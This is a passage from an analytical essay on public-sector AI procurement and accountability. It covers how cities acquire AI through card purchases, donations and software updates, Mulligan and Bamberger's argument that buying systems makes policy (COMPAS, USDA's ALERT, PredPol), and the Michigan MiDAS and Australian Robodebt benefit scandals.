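The anthropologist Larkin also objects to the idea that infrastructure is invisible until it breaks. He calls it "flatly untenable" as a general description, and lists his own earlier work among the studies that repeated it. Mongolians called electricity "Lenin's light" because it was a potent symbol of the modern state. Residents of a Mumbai slum knew their two water pipes by the names of the political parties that had supplied them. When Indonesia launched its Palapa satellite, President Suharto pressed a button disguised as a jewel on a ceremonial dagger.

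These examples refute the slogan, but they are a weaker objection to Star and Ruhleder's account, which already recognised that plumbing is visible to a plumber. Still, officials cannot explain why an AI system goes unnoticed just by calling it infrastructure. Larkin advises asking how people use visibility and invisibility, and why. San Diego's streetlights were in plain view, but the city presented them as a way to save energy. Similarly, a mayor can launch a chatbot at a press conference without anyone asking which questions it will refuse.

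Paperwork can also make something look as if it has had attention. Larkin describes housing for Aboriginal Australians with pipes that did not connect to any sewer but still allowed officials to write reports and satisfy budgets. A contract file that records "human oversight: yes" may be just as reassuring, even if the caseworker approves every suggestion in two seconds.

### How AI gets in without a tender

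The interviews by Johnson and colleagues are the most detailed evidence here on how this happens in US cities. The researchers started with professional contacts in four cities, who introduced them to people in others. Seven of the eight cities they invited agreed to take part. Between December 2023 and June 2024, they interviewed 19 city employees for 60 to 90 minutes each, asking them to walk through a typical AI purchase and then describe what made it difficult. At least two researchers coded each transcript and settled their differences. The team also checked the accounts against purchasing handbooks, policies and contract templates where it could get them.

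Sixteen of the 19 worked in IT or innovation departments, two in management and budget, and one in human resources. Ten were from cities with more than 500,000 residents and only three from cities with fewer than 200,000.

Many cities let staff make small purchases with a government payment card, without inviting bids. A procurement director explained that the spending limits are meant to "triage risk" by directing attention to the most expensive projects. But an IT director said there was little control over, or even knowledge of, what departments bought below a five-figure limit. The IT director also recalled an employee using a free transcription tool that could have exposed residents' information. US agencies can get frontier models through discounted government-wide deals, and the price of these deals is a similarly poor guide to their importance.

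Donated software can avoid scrutiny altogether. *Want Accountable AI in Government?* (Johnson, Silva and Heidari, 2025) describes how New Orleans police used software donated by the data company Palantir to decide where to send officers. Because the software was a gift, the deal did not trigger the usual council debate and approval, and the public learned of it only in 2018. One city in the paper's interviews avoided this loophole by sending even donations through its central review and requiring a contract and a written description of the work.

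A city can also "piggyback" on a contract another government negotiated. This saves months, but the city often accepts the existing terms, so any AI clauses in its own template don't apply.

AI was hardest to control when it was added to software already under contract. Six employees had struggled to disable such features, and two said that vendors had refused to let them opt out. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker, but most cities cannot give up their email as easily.

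One employee told the researchers that their city had never bought any AI, although colleagues said it had. Three of the cities had set up separate AI reviews, which could cover free tools as well as paid ones. An analyst in one city was fairly confident of spotting AI because every request went through a single purchasing system. Elsewhere, IT staff might hear about a product only after a formal solicitation had started.

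Johnson and colleagues conclude that cities acquire most of their AI outside the formal process. The interviews are good evidence that these routes exist and of why staff use them, but nobody counted the purchases, so "most" is an informed guess. It could be an underestimate, because employees can describe only the AI they have found out about, or an overestimate, because people may remember the troublesome cases best. The sample included no vendors or residents, and nobody from a police or benefits department. The cities are anonymous, so other researchers cannot check the accounts. Several of the new reviews were in their first year, and cities may handle these purchases differently now.

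The Executive Office of the President's *Memo 25-22 (Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government)* (2025) sets rules for how federal agencies buy AI but exempts "any common commercial product within which artificial intelligence is embedded". To decide whether a product is exempt, an agency considers whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial uses apart from AI. A word processor that suggests text would probably be exempt, but probably not if the agency used it mainly for its AI.

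Without an exemption like this, officials would have to review every spell checker. But the exemption is based on the product's purpose, even though the effect on a claimant depends on what the AI does. An agency could use an exempt word processor to summarise disability claims. Separate federal rules on high-impact uses of AI might still apply, but only if somebody recognised that use as high-impact.

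### An update to the office software

In July 2026, Microsoft gave its business customers about two weeks to decide whether to accept a change to Copilot, the AI assistant in its office software. According to Microsoft's *OpenAI models will soon be available as a subprocessor* (2026), the change would let customers use models that OpenAI runs on its own computers, as well as those Microsoft runs. The setting would be off from 9 July, then turn on automatically on 24 July for eligible customers whose administrators had done nothing. Administrators could refuse, but some features might then be unavailable.

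Vendors can choose the opposite default. Microsoft's *Connect to AI subprocessor* says that models from the AI developer Anthropic are off by default in the European Union and the United Kingdom. It also says the models were not then available in Microsoft's US government services because they lacked a federal security certification. *Anthropic models coming to Microsoft 365 Copilot Government Community Cloud (GCC)* (2026) describes a later setting that lets administrators in one of those services turn the models on. An opt-in setting at least requires someone to decide, though that person may be an administrator acting alone.

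Suppose the imaginary city's benefits staff use an office suite that the city licensed four years ago. An update adds an assistant that summarises each tenant's letters, sorts the inbox by urgency and drafts replies. Another company runs the model. The assistant is on by default and costs nothing extra, so the invoice stays the same and the contract needs no amendment. A systems administrator reads the update notice, confirms that the feature meets the city's security rules, and leaves it on.

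| What the update settles | Why people might disagree | Where a new purchase could have raised it |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers may read a summary instead of the letters | Most tenants get faster answers, but a caseworker may miss an eviction date | Defining the need |
| How much the summary leaves out | A shorter summary saves more time and omits more facts | Performance requirements in the request for proposals |
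| Which messages count as urgent | Tenants who write calmly or in halting English may wait longer | Scoring the bids and watching a demonstration |
| Another company handles tenants' letters | A better model may be worth some loss of control over private information, or may not | Security review and contract negotiation |
| Which replies the assistant refuses to draft | A rule against violent content could block a letter about domestic abuse | Negotiation over the vendor's usage policy |
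| Nobody tells tenants or counts the omissions | Telling them and checking the summaries would take staff time | Reporting terms and the council's approval |

Only the administrator saw the update, whereas a new purchase would have put the assistant in front of the head of benefits, a scoring panel, lawyers and the council, any of whom might have questioned it. That would not have guaranteed better questions, since the city bought its ranking tool through the full procedure and still failed to ask how many honest households the tool would flag.

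The administrator's check was also unsuited to the problem. If caseworkers open 500 files a week and the summary omits an important fact in 1% of them, five tenants a week may get a decision based on incomplete information. The software is working as designed in all five cases, so the administrator has no reason to look at any of them.

By the time the contract comes up for renewal, turning the assistant off may be hard. Star observed that even one extra button can seriously disrupt people's work, because they remember a task as a sequence of steps.

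A city can't hold a council debate about every update. Most are trivial, and delaying a security patch could expose the records the city wants to protect. An administrator could reasonably approve those and ask for a second opinion only when an update ranks, summarises or recommends something about a resident.

### Who fails to notice

New Orleans police knew about Palantir's software, but residents and key council members did not. The police could have disclosed it at any time, so a duty to publish gifts as well as purchases would have done much to fix the problem.

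Publication would not have been enough in Mountain View, because the police didn't know about the data sharing they would have had to disclose. The City of Mountain View found that the statewide search function had allowed Flock Safety to open 29 of the city's 30 licence-plate cameras to California agencies the police had not approved. The city credits a police audit with uncovering the problems, while Mountain View Voice's *Mountain View police turn off license plate cameras after data sharing breach* (2026) says the discovery followed the newspaper's request for public records. In both accounts, someone outside Flock had to look for the problems. Flock had kept no records of the nationwide searches, so it could not tell whether anyone had received the city's data through them. The police chief lost confidence in Flock and turned the cameras off. Officials in this position need the vendor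 to ask before it changes a setting, and they need their own access to the logs to check.

Sometimes even the vendor can't explain an AI system's results. In Planning Magazine's *The Powerful Tool Behind Your AI Buying Decisions*, Emily Royall, who used to lead San Antonio's work on emerging technology, imagines a public works department that hires a planning firm to assess the city's streets. The firm brings in another company, which grades the streets with AI. A council member then asks why the wealthiest neighbourhoods are first in line for repairs. The department and the planning firm may both be unable to answer, because neither built the model.

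Vendor disclosures would be of limited use here because the planning firm can't disclose what it doesn't know. The city could require the firm to get the information from its subcontractor, but even the company that built the model may never have compared its grades across rich and poor neighbourhoods. For the AI purchases it covers, the federal memo requires agencies that run independent evaluations to use test data they have defined themselves, which the vendor should not have access to. More simply, a city could send an inspector to grade 50 streets in each kind of neighbourhood and compare the results with the model's. In the benefits office, a caseworker could compare 50 summaries with the original letters.

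## The argument that buying an AI system makes policy

A caseworker who compares 50 summaries with the original letters can measure how much the software leaves out, but somebody still has to decide how much omission is acceptable. When a US federal agency makes such a decision in a written rule, it usually has to publish a draft, invite comments and give reasons that a court can review. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019), in *Procurement as Policy*, argue that agencies skip these steps when they buy a machine-learning system with the decision already built in.

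The argument has four premises. First, designing an AI system means choosing its goals, which risks to accept and what limits to put on staff's later decisions, and these choices are policy. Second, agencies that buy systems leave these choices to vendors. Third, federal law exempts contracts and agency management from the public consultation it requires for rules. Fourth, the right to challenge a contract award belongs largely to losing bidders. If all four are true, agencies are making policy without giving reasons for it or hearing from the people it affects.

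### Gender in a sentencing score

The article opens with the case that led to the Supreme Court of Wisconsin's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed that Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report that rated him a high risk on all three scales of COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending that Chouldechova analysed. The judge cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, in ruling out probation, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

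Loomis argued that his COMPAS scores took his gender into account and that a court may not base a sentence on gender. Nobody in court could say how COMPAS used gender, because its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. Loomis thought the tool counted being male as a risk factor. The state said the tool assessed men and women the same way, then compared each person with a "norming" group of the same gender.

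These two methods can change scores in opposite directions. Men reoffend more often than women on average, so a tool that counts being male as a risk factor gives a man a higher score than a woman with the same record. A tool that ranks people only against their own gender may give the woman the higher score, because the same record can place her higher among women than it places the man among men.

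The court upheld the sentence without establishing which method COMPAS used. It held that taking gender into account made the tool more accurate, which helped defendants too, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on gender. Mulligan and Bamberger reply that accuracy doesn't settle whether the tool should use gender. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the US Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 and men only at 21, although the state had statistics to support the distinction. But that case concerned the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, which Loomis had not invoked.

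Wisconsin's Department of Corrections chose COMPAS in 2012 to help its own staff supervise and treat offenders. Mulligan and Bamberger found no evidence that anyone in the state deliberated about gender, either then or when judges began to use the scores. In 2017 the US Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Supreme Court, conceded that the use of gender in such scores was "a serious constitutional question". He nevertheless advised the Court not to hear Loomis's appeal, partly because the vendor's secrecy left it unclear how COMPAS accounted for gender, and the Court declined to hear it.

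The case is weaker evidence that the score harmed Loomis, because the trial judge said the sentence would have been the same without it. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin also ruled that judges may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long. Every report containing the scores must now carry warnings, including that the method is secret and that no study has yet checked the tool on Wisconsin's population. Mulligan and Bamberger doubt that judges have the training to know what such warnings mean for the defendant in front of them.

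### Five places where design makes policy

Mulligan and Bamberger identify five points at which designers can make policy, starting with what a system optimises and the assumptions about people that come with that goal. Their example is a system for detecting fraud in food stamps, the federal benefit that helps poor households buy groceries. Some shopkeepers illegally give customers cash for their benefits. The US Department of Agriculture (USDA), which runs the programme, searches card payment records for signs of this.

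The Seattle Times' *USDA disqualifies three Somalian markets from accepting federal food stamps* (2002) reports on three shops that sold halal meat. In a letter to one of them, USDA noted that customers were spending several hundred dollars at a time, when the average purchase at such a market in Washington state was $13.83. Some totals were whole-dollar amounts. Several households had made large purchases within minutes of one another, although the shop had only one cash register.

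The owners had an explanation for each pattern. Families shopped once a month, so they spent a lot. They sometimes arrived together in one car, so they paid within minutes of one another. And they phoned ahead to order beef or goat by dollar amount, so the totals were even and their bags were ready.

A USDA spokeswoman denied that the agency was targeting Somalis, saying that the payment records it starts with don't immediately show whether a shop serves a particular ethnic group. Without that information, the system also couldn't allow for how such a group shopped. Mulligan and Bamberger see the choice between one model of normal shopping for everyone and separate models for different groups as a policy decision. Separate models might keep honest grocers from being wrongly suspected, but they might also make it easier for dishonest ones to cheat.

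Neither account settles whether the shops were innocent, though a local officer reversed the disqualification of a similar shop in Portland. The system may not have used machine learning in 2002. USDA later described it, under the name ALERT, as a form of data mining that the agency was improving with more advanced tools. But even if it used fixed rules, somebody had to decide which payments were suspicious. According to The Intercept's *How an Algorithm Kicks Small Businesses Out of the Food Stamps Program* (2018), a USDA analyst who had worked with ALERT for more than a decade testified in 2017 that he had no idea who had originally set its parameters.

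Designers also make policy when they choose what a system will predict. Developers of tools like COMPAS use new arrests as a stand-in for new crimes. According to research the article cites, police arrest Black people more often than white people for the same behaviour. A model that predicts arrests accurately may therefore still overstate how often Black defendants reoffend.

The type of model is another such choice. Dozens of US police departments, including Los Angeles's, adopted PredPol without any public process. The program predicts where crimes will happen, using a model that seismologists use for earthquakes. The model divides crimes into background events, which occur at some underlying rate in each place, and aftershocks, which earlier crimes set off nearby.

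Suppose a street averages one burglary every ten weeks, a background rate of 0.1 a week. After a burglary, the model might add 0.08 to its prediction for the following week, 0.04 for the week after and 0.02 for the week after that, with smaller additions for neighbouring streets. (These numbers are invented.) The program totals the background rate and these additions for each place, and police can then patrol the places with the highest totals.

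Aftershocks of an earthquake become rarer with time and distance. Mulligan and Bamberger object that crimes need not behave this way. A burglar who notices a patrol may move across town, and different crimes may have different aftershocks or none. Police also learn of many crimes only if someone reports them. If residents of one street are afraid to call the police, the model has no record of the crimes there.

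These are good reasons to test the model, but they don't make the choice of model a value choice in itself. A department could compare PredPol's predictions with later crimes and stop using it if it did badly, though unreported crimes would distort the test too. Mulligan and Bamberger don't report the results of any such test. Whichever model it used, a department would still have to decide which crimes to predict and what officers should do on the streets the program picks.

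Training data can matter in a similar way. The article quotes a 2007 review for California's prison department, which found that a COMPAS dataset left out eight groups of inmates who might have greater needs, including people with mental health classifications, and relied largely on what offenders said about themselves. The reviewers could not recommend using COMPAS on individuals. But the Supreme Court of Wisconsin also cites a 2010 study for the same department that found the tool reliable overall, although only the scale for general reoffending, and not the one for violence, met the conventional standard.

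Finally, designers and managers make policy when they decide how staff will work with a system. Amazon's face-matching service, Rekognition, had a default confidence threshold of 80%. The American Civil Liberties Union found that at that setting it wrongly matched 28 members of Congress, about 5%, with people who had been arrested. A disproportionate number of the 28 were African American or Latino. Amazon's manual recommended 99% for many police uses, but a department that kept the default would use 80%.

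Mulligan and Bamberger also worry about rules, such as one in New Jersey, under which a judge may have to explain on the record why she departed from a risk tool's recommendation. Following the tool takes less time and is safer for the judge if the defendant later commits a crime. New Jersey's rule may be a bad one, but it is in a statute, so legislators chose it openly and voters can hold them accountable for it.

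### What agencies could produce when asked

Mulligan and Bamberger rely largely on a study of public records for their premise that agencies leave design to vendors. In that study, *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City*, Brauneis and Goodman requested records on six algorithmic programs used by 42 agencies in 23 states. According to Mulligan and Bamberger, only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, supplied both its algorithm, including the weight of every factor, and substantial detail about how its developers had made it. In most cases, the documents showed that the agency did not have access to the algorithm or to the process that produced it. Most of the public bodies had no record of what problem they wanted the model to solve or how they would measure success. Of the sixteen courts asked about a risk tool other than COMPAS, one gave some information, and most of the others said that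 the law exempted them.

An agency that refuses a records request may know more than it releases. Some agencies in the study cited trade secrets, and others feared that people would learn to game the system. The missing statements of purpose are better evidence than the missing algorithms, because a vendor's trade secrets don't cover an agency's reasons for buying a system.

Allegheny County's answer suggests that an agency can use such a system and still know how it works. By contrast, USDA commissioned ALERT, so it could presumably have specified the parameters, but its analyst didn't know who had chosen them. Poor record-keeping may be as much to blame as procurement.

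### The exemption for contracts

The Administrative Procedure Act requires US federal agencies to consult the public on new rules, a procedure lawyers call "notice and comment". The Act exempts matters relating to agency management and to "public property, loans, grants, benefits, or contracts". The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which collects federal taxes, has similarly described its data and predictive modelling as "internal enforcement policy" that needs no public feedback.

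Officials have long known that the exemption can hide important decisions. In 1969 the Administrative Conference of the United States, which advises on agency procedure, recommended ending it for contracts and benefits. Some agencies gave it up voluntarily, including USDA, which followed notice and comment for such matters from 1971 to 2013. The Seattle grocers lost their right to take food stamps during that period, so if USDA never consulted the public about the patterns it treated as suspicious, the contracts exemption was probably not the reason. Officials may not have thought of the patterns as a rule or, like the IRS, may have regarded them as an internal matter.

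The exemption removes only the duty to consult. A court can still set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored relevant evidence or failed to connect the facts to its decision. Mulligan and Bamberger base their proposal on this duty to give reasons. The Act binds only federal agencies, so the exemption doesn't explain how Wisconsin's prison officials or the Los Angeles police, who answer to state and local law, came to use their software.

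### Which choices need reasons

Mulligan and Bamberger would not require a reasoned decision when an agency buys a system that mainly helps it run itself, such as software that monitors its network security. For systems that affect the public, they take two questions from earlier court cases.

One test is whether a choice limits what the agency can decide later. In *Pickus v. United States Board of Parole* (1974), a federal appeals court considered two sets of guidelines for releasing prisoners. The first listed nine categories of factors, with 32 subcategories. The second was a table that gave the range of months a prisoner would serve, based on six classes of offence and four bands of a "salient factor score". Staff calculated the score mechanically from fixed criteria with fixed weights, much as a risk tool does now. The board argued that the guidelines were only general statements of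 policy. The court held that they would substantially affect parole decisions in practice, and that the public should have had a chance to comment. In *Community Nutrition Institute v. Young* (1987), the same court ruled similarly on numerical limits for contaminants in food, although the Food and Drug Administration argued that the limits were not binding.

The other question is whether the agency made a normative choice between ways of implementing a law. A USDA regulation required "appropriate" fencing for dangerous animals, and an internal memorandum later set the height at eight feet. In *Hoctor v. U.S. Department of Agriculture* (1996), Judge Richard Posner rejected the eight-foot requirement because the department had adopted it without the proper procedure. He reasoned that the more specific such a requirement is, the harder it is to believe that the agency was only spelling out what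 the law already meant. The EU's AI Act calls for an "appropriate" level of accuracy, which raises the same problem when a vendor turns it into a percentage.

Courts have already applied similar reasoning to the trade-off between false alarms and missed cases. In 1990 an appeals court considered whether carbon monoxide monitors gave miners enough protection, and sent the decision back to the mine safety agency, which had analysed missed cases but ignored false alarms. Mulligan and Bamberger want the same scrutiny when an agency buys a product with such a trade-off built in. The agency would have to show that it knew about the choice and had a reason for its decision, though it would not always need a full notice-and-comment procedure.

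### Five settings in one tool

The federal cases would not bind the imaginary city, but it could still use the two questions as a checklist for its ranking tool.

| Setting | Does it limit later decisions? | Is it a value choice? | Who should decide? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error threshold | Yes, if investigators open only flagged claims | Yes, it trades wrongful investigations against missed fraud | The council, with written reasons |
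| Target variable: past overpayments | Yes, because underpaid households never reach the list | Yes, it favours recovering money over paying people correctly | The council, with written reasons |
| One model for all households, or a separate one for seasonal workers | Yes, because it fixes what counts as a suspicious income | Yes, it affects which honest people face investigation | The head of benefits, after hearing from caseworkers and claimants |
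| Whether an investigator needs approval to skip a flagged claim | Yes, directly | Yes, it weighs consistency against personal judgement | The head of benefits, with written reasons |
| Learning rate | No, if engineers choose it by agreed tests | No, on the same condition | The engineers |

The separate model raises the same issue as the Seattle shops. A farmworker who earns a year's income in five months may look like someone hiding a job. A caseworker would probably know this when an engineer wouldn't.

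The learning rate controls how much a program adjusts a model after each round of mistakes during training. It is as precise as Posner's eight feet, but precision alone doesn't make a number a value choice. Engineers try several rates and keep the one that does best on a test, and a council debate would add nothing. But the engineers need to know how the council weighs the two kinds of error, because what counts as "best" depends on it. If two rates produce models that are equally good overall but wrongly flag different groups, the engineers should report this instead of picking one themselves.

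The two questions are harder to apply to software that leaves staff formally free to decide. An assistant that summarises tenants' letters doesn't decide anything, and an agency could call it office management. Whether it limits caseworkers' decisions depends on whether they still read the letters. The *Pickus* court was willing to look at practical effects like this, but someone has to collect evidence of them first.

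### Delay, elections and existing law

The obvious objection to requiring consultation and reasons is the time and work involved. Mulligan and Bamberger themselves call federal procurement notoriously slow, and a vendor may retrain its model several times before an agency has finished one round of consultation. This is a good argument against notice and comment for every update, but a weaker one against giving reasons, which agencies already do for ordinary paperwork. The IRS formally reviewed written instructions to staff for errors and for harm to taxpayers, but it did not do the same for instructions embedded in automated systems. The Taxpayer Advocate, an official within the IRS, asked for the same review for both, without success. Since the IRS could review an instruction in a memo, it could probably have reviewed the same instruction in software.

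Software may also replace decisions that were no better reasoned. The Supreme Court of Wisconsin observed that officials had often left treatment and supervision to a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice. A written formula could make policy easier to examine, but only if someone outside the vendor can read it, and no one outside the vendor could read COMPAS's formula. A vendor's choice also affects more people than one judge's prejudice does, because it applies to every case in the state.

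Ohio's legislature told its prison department to choose a single validated risk tool for purposes that include sentencing, and Kentucky's told judges to consider such assessments. Both legislatures openly decided to use risk scores and legitimately delegated the details, so elected officials could say that they already have a mandate. But a vote for "a validated tool" doesn't settle whether to compare women only with women. If the department leaves that choice to a vendor, nobody with a mandate has made it.

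Two other legal scholars, Cary Coglianese and David Lehr, have more confidence in ordinary administrative law. In *Regulating by Robot* (2017), they imagined agencies automating whole tasks, such as reviewing mergers, and argued that much of this could fit within existing legal limits. They argued that officials can remain in charge by choosing a system's goal and checking that it performs, without explaining every prediction. Mulligan and Bamberger also rely on existing law, so the disagreement is mainly about whether officials will take these steps unprompted. Wisconsin started using COMPAS before checking it on the state's own population, which suggests that some officials won't take them.

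Ordinary law also lets people challenge decisions afterwards. Grocers can ask USDA for an administrative review, but The Intercept reports that in 2017 USDA reversed only 20 disqualifications out of 1,283 requests. Many of the other grocers may have been guilty. USDA says that its staff, not ALERT, decide whether to charge a shop, after looking at the shop's history and inventory.

A grocer can learn more in federal court, where a lawyer can see USDA's records and question its officials under oath. Porfirio Mejia, who ran a grocery in New York, let neighbours buy food on credit and pay when their benefits arrived, and the large payments triggered ALERT. He accepts that giving credit broke the rules but says he never traded cash for benefits. He did not go to court because he decided a lawyer would cost too much, and he lost 35 to 40% of his income.

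Some disputes of this kind don't involve an algorithm. The Daily Journal's *Halal Market challenges SNAP suspension amid broader federal crackdown* (2026) describes a lawsuit by a West Sacramento shop that USDA suspended from SNAP after an undercover investigator used benefits to buy forks, petroleum jelly and other ineligible items. The shop argues that neither the law nor USDA's public rules define the "common" and "major" ineligible items in the charge against it. An agency can evidently keep policy in unpublished categories without buying software, and Coglianese and Lehr could fairly say that the same law should cover both such categories and purchased software.

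### Regulation by contract

Mulligan and Bamberger concentrate on how an agency adopts a system, but the agency and the vendor may keep negotiating for years. Sanchez-Graells, a law professor at the University of Bristol, calls this regulation by contract in the short essay *Public Procurement, Digitalisation, and the Values Challenges* (2024). Legislators can't sensibly set one accuracy requirement for every public system, so the agency and the vendor settle the requirement for each system between themselves.

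Even after they agree on a figure such as 90%, they have to decide over what period to measure it, how many wrong results in a row are tolerable and what the vendor must do about them. A tool that is right 95% of the time from January to November and 35% of the time in December still averages 90% over the year, if it handles the same number of cases each month. It would meet a 90% target measured yearly but miss one measured monthly, because most claimants in December got a wrong result.

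Sanchez-Graells expects the vendor to have the advantage in these talks because it usually has more technical skill and economic power, and often assesses its own compliance. He therefore proposes a separate regulator for AI in the public sector. He argues from incentives and doesn't measure how often vendors get their way. However, Brauneis and Goodman's requests suggest that many agencies would have little information to bargain with.

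In *AI Procurement and the Capture of Public Purpose*, Sinha (2025) makes a similar complaint about the European Union. He argues that a few vendors of digital identity systems have set the agenda for the governments that buy from them, to the detriment of designs that protect privacy better. EU institutions have a treaty duty to state the reasons for their acts, but Sinha thinks nobody enforces it strictly enough. He wants legislatures and governments to settle the goals, after public consultation, before anyone approaches a vendor.

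Clear goals at the start may not be enough, because the people who negotiate a contract are often not the people who enforce it. Sanchez-Graells points out that enforcement usually falls to the unit that uses the system, and that unit has its own targets. In the imaginary city, that would be the benefits department. Suppose the council had written a limit on wrongful flags into the contract, and the vendor then offered an update that caught more fraud but exceeded the limit. The head of benefits, whose job is to reduce losses, could waive the limit in an email to the vendor.

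## Three automated benefit systems

Officials in Michigan, Australia and the Dutch city of Rotterdam automated checks on benefit claimants, and all three governments later dropped or restricted their systems. We can use each case to test the definition of relabelling, in which a technical or commercial description keeps a value choice from a body that would otherwise have considered it.

### Michigan's automatic fraud findings

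In October 2013, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. According to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016), the system decided whether people qualified for benefits and whether recipients had committed fraud. An agency that automates fraud findings has to choose how much evidence justifies an accusation and whether an official should review the accusation first.

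Claimants described the choices built into MiDAS in a federal lawsuit, *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019). When a claim didn't match an employer's records, the system sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If the claimant didn't answer within ten days, it recorded a finding of fraud. Some questionnaires went to online accounts that people had stopped checking when their benefits ended. The system therefore treated silence as evidence of dishonesty, although people may have failed to reply for other reasons, such as having found a job or moved house.

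The agency was replacing an old computer system and introduced automatic fraud findings as a feature of that IT upgrade. Fast Enterprises built MiDAS, SAS supplied fraud-detection software and CSG Government Solutions helped manage the project. The claimants sued all three companies as well as agency officials. A decade later MiDAS was out of date, and the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) told auditors that dependence on its vendor had made it harder to make necessary changes.

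The accused could appeal if they received the notice and understood it. Michigan's Auditor General reported in April 2016 that the agency needed to explain better why it was accusing people. State legislators and the federal government, which oversees state unemployment insurance, could have objected to automatic findings in principle. Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman, eventually did, calling the practice "completely reckless" and a violation of federal law (Michigan Public, 2016). By then the agency had said that employees would double-check the system's findings.

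Levin was responding to a state review that found 93% of the fraud findings it examined were wrong. The Associated Press (2017) reported that the computer had decided these cases. The figure is not from the Auditor General's 2016 report, which criticised how the agency communicated with claimants. If only 7% of a batch of findings are correct, the formula for error thresholds implies that making all of them is worthwhile only if missing a fraud is more than 13 times as bad as making a false accusation. That weighting would be hard to defend in Michigan, where the agency could reclaim the benefits and add a penalty of up to four times their value. FOX 17 found innocent people who had been fined tens of thousands of dollars.

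A further review produced a lower figure. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported that the agency was checking about 28,000 cases from 2013 to 2015 and had reversed 47.5% of those it reviewed that year. The two reviews covered different sets of cases, so neither gives an error rate for MiDAS as a whole. Some people whose fraud findings the agency reversed may still have been overpaid through an honest mistake.

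MiDAS could also be too lenient. Michigan Capitol Confidential describes a later audit that found the agency had set penalties too low at least half the time and may have missed $840 million. The auditors said the agency had not programmed its fraud software correctly.

Claimants, their lawyers and local reporters made the problems public. FOX 17 had been running stories on wrongly accused people for a year before the Auditor General's report. Compensation took much longer. In *Bauserman v. Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022), the Michigan Supreme Court ruled that claimants could seek damages from the state for violating their right to due process. The state agreed later that year to pay $20 million. In December 2023, the state was still planning to replace the software, according to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA says latest audit addresses pandemic-era issues either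 resolved or addressed* (2023).

### Australia's averaged incomes

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which also began as an attempt to recover overpaid benefits, relied on a calculation simple enough to do by hand. Benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave income for the year, so the scheme averaged the annual figure across fortnights.

In a hypothetical case, a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and correctly claims a benefit for the other half. The tax record shows A$13,000 for the year, which averages A$500 over 26 fortnights, so the student appears to have hidden A$500 of income in every fortnight on benefits. The student has to find old payslips to show that the debt doesn't exist. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips that were at least five years old.

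The government therefore had to choose how many people to pursue for money they might not owe, and whether the state or the recipient should prove the facts. Officially, it described the scheme in terms of money. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, traced the scheme to a Department of Human Services proposal that the Minister for Social Services put forward in 2015 as a budget measure. Catherine Holmes, who led the inquiry, wrote in a preface reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) that officials had thought little about the effect on recipients and had gone to great lengths to oblige ministers "on a quest for savings".

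Although private firms helped collect the debts, the department developed Robodebt itself, so the scheme is less direct evidence about procurement than MiDAS.

Many people could have objected, and some did. According to the Law Society Journal's *Crude, cruel and unlawful*, the Department of Social Services sought legal advice on the proposal and was told in November 2014 that averaging did not comply with the legislation. Members of the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, which hears benefit disputes, later rejected averaging in many cases. The scheme nevertheless continued until 2019, according to Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform*. Neilson (2023) recounts in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that the department's legal team looked for advice in September 2017 that would justify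 the practice.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth (No 2)* (2021), a Federal Court judge said the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. It had collected about A$751 million of this. Holmes also heard from mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices. Albanese's *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* quotes the inquiry's finding that the scheme traumatised people "on the off-chance they might owe money".

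Recipients and their lawyers had complained for years, but the scheme unravelled only in November 2019, when the government conceded in a test case that one such debt was unlawful. APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's financial regulator, lists the 2020 settlement of a class action, the cancellation of every debt that relied on averaging, and an apology from the prime minister, Scott Morrison. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation to the refunds, or less than A$300 per person. In September 2025, after the inquiry had revealed how much officials knew, the government agreed to pay another A$475 million. The inquiry had also referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (2026), which published its report on them in March 2026, nearly three years after the referral.

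Parts of this look like relabelling, since "averaging" sounds like plain arithmetic and "budget measure" refers only to cost. In June 2014 the Department of Human Services outlined the scheme internally without identifying the law as an obstacle, perhaps innocently. But whether averaging was lawful was a legal question rather than a value choice, and government lawyers had answered it by the end of that year. Holmes found that the proposal Cabinet considered in 2015 mentioned neither averaging nor any need for new legislation, and that officials had used "dishonesty and collusion" to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

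If officials had kept the bland description but attached the lawyers' advice, ministers would probably have had to drop the plan or ask Parliament to change the law, and Parliament could then have debated who should have to prove a debt. If officials had instead described averaging frankly but withheld the advice, ministers who wanted the savings might well have approved it anyway. Withholding the advice therefore did more than the bland description to prevent debate about the choice, so Robodebt is mainly a case of concealment.

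### Rotterdam's risk model

From 2017 to 2021 Rotterdam used a machine-learning model to help select which of its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients to re-examine. The city hired the consultancy Accenture and a local university of applied sciences to develop it with municipal staff. Gemeente Rotterdam's internal draft *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018) records several of their value choices.

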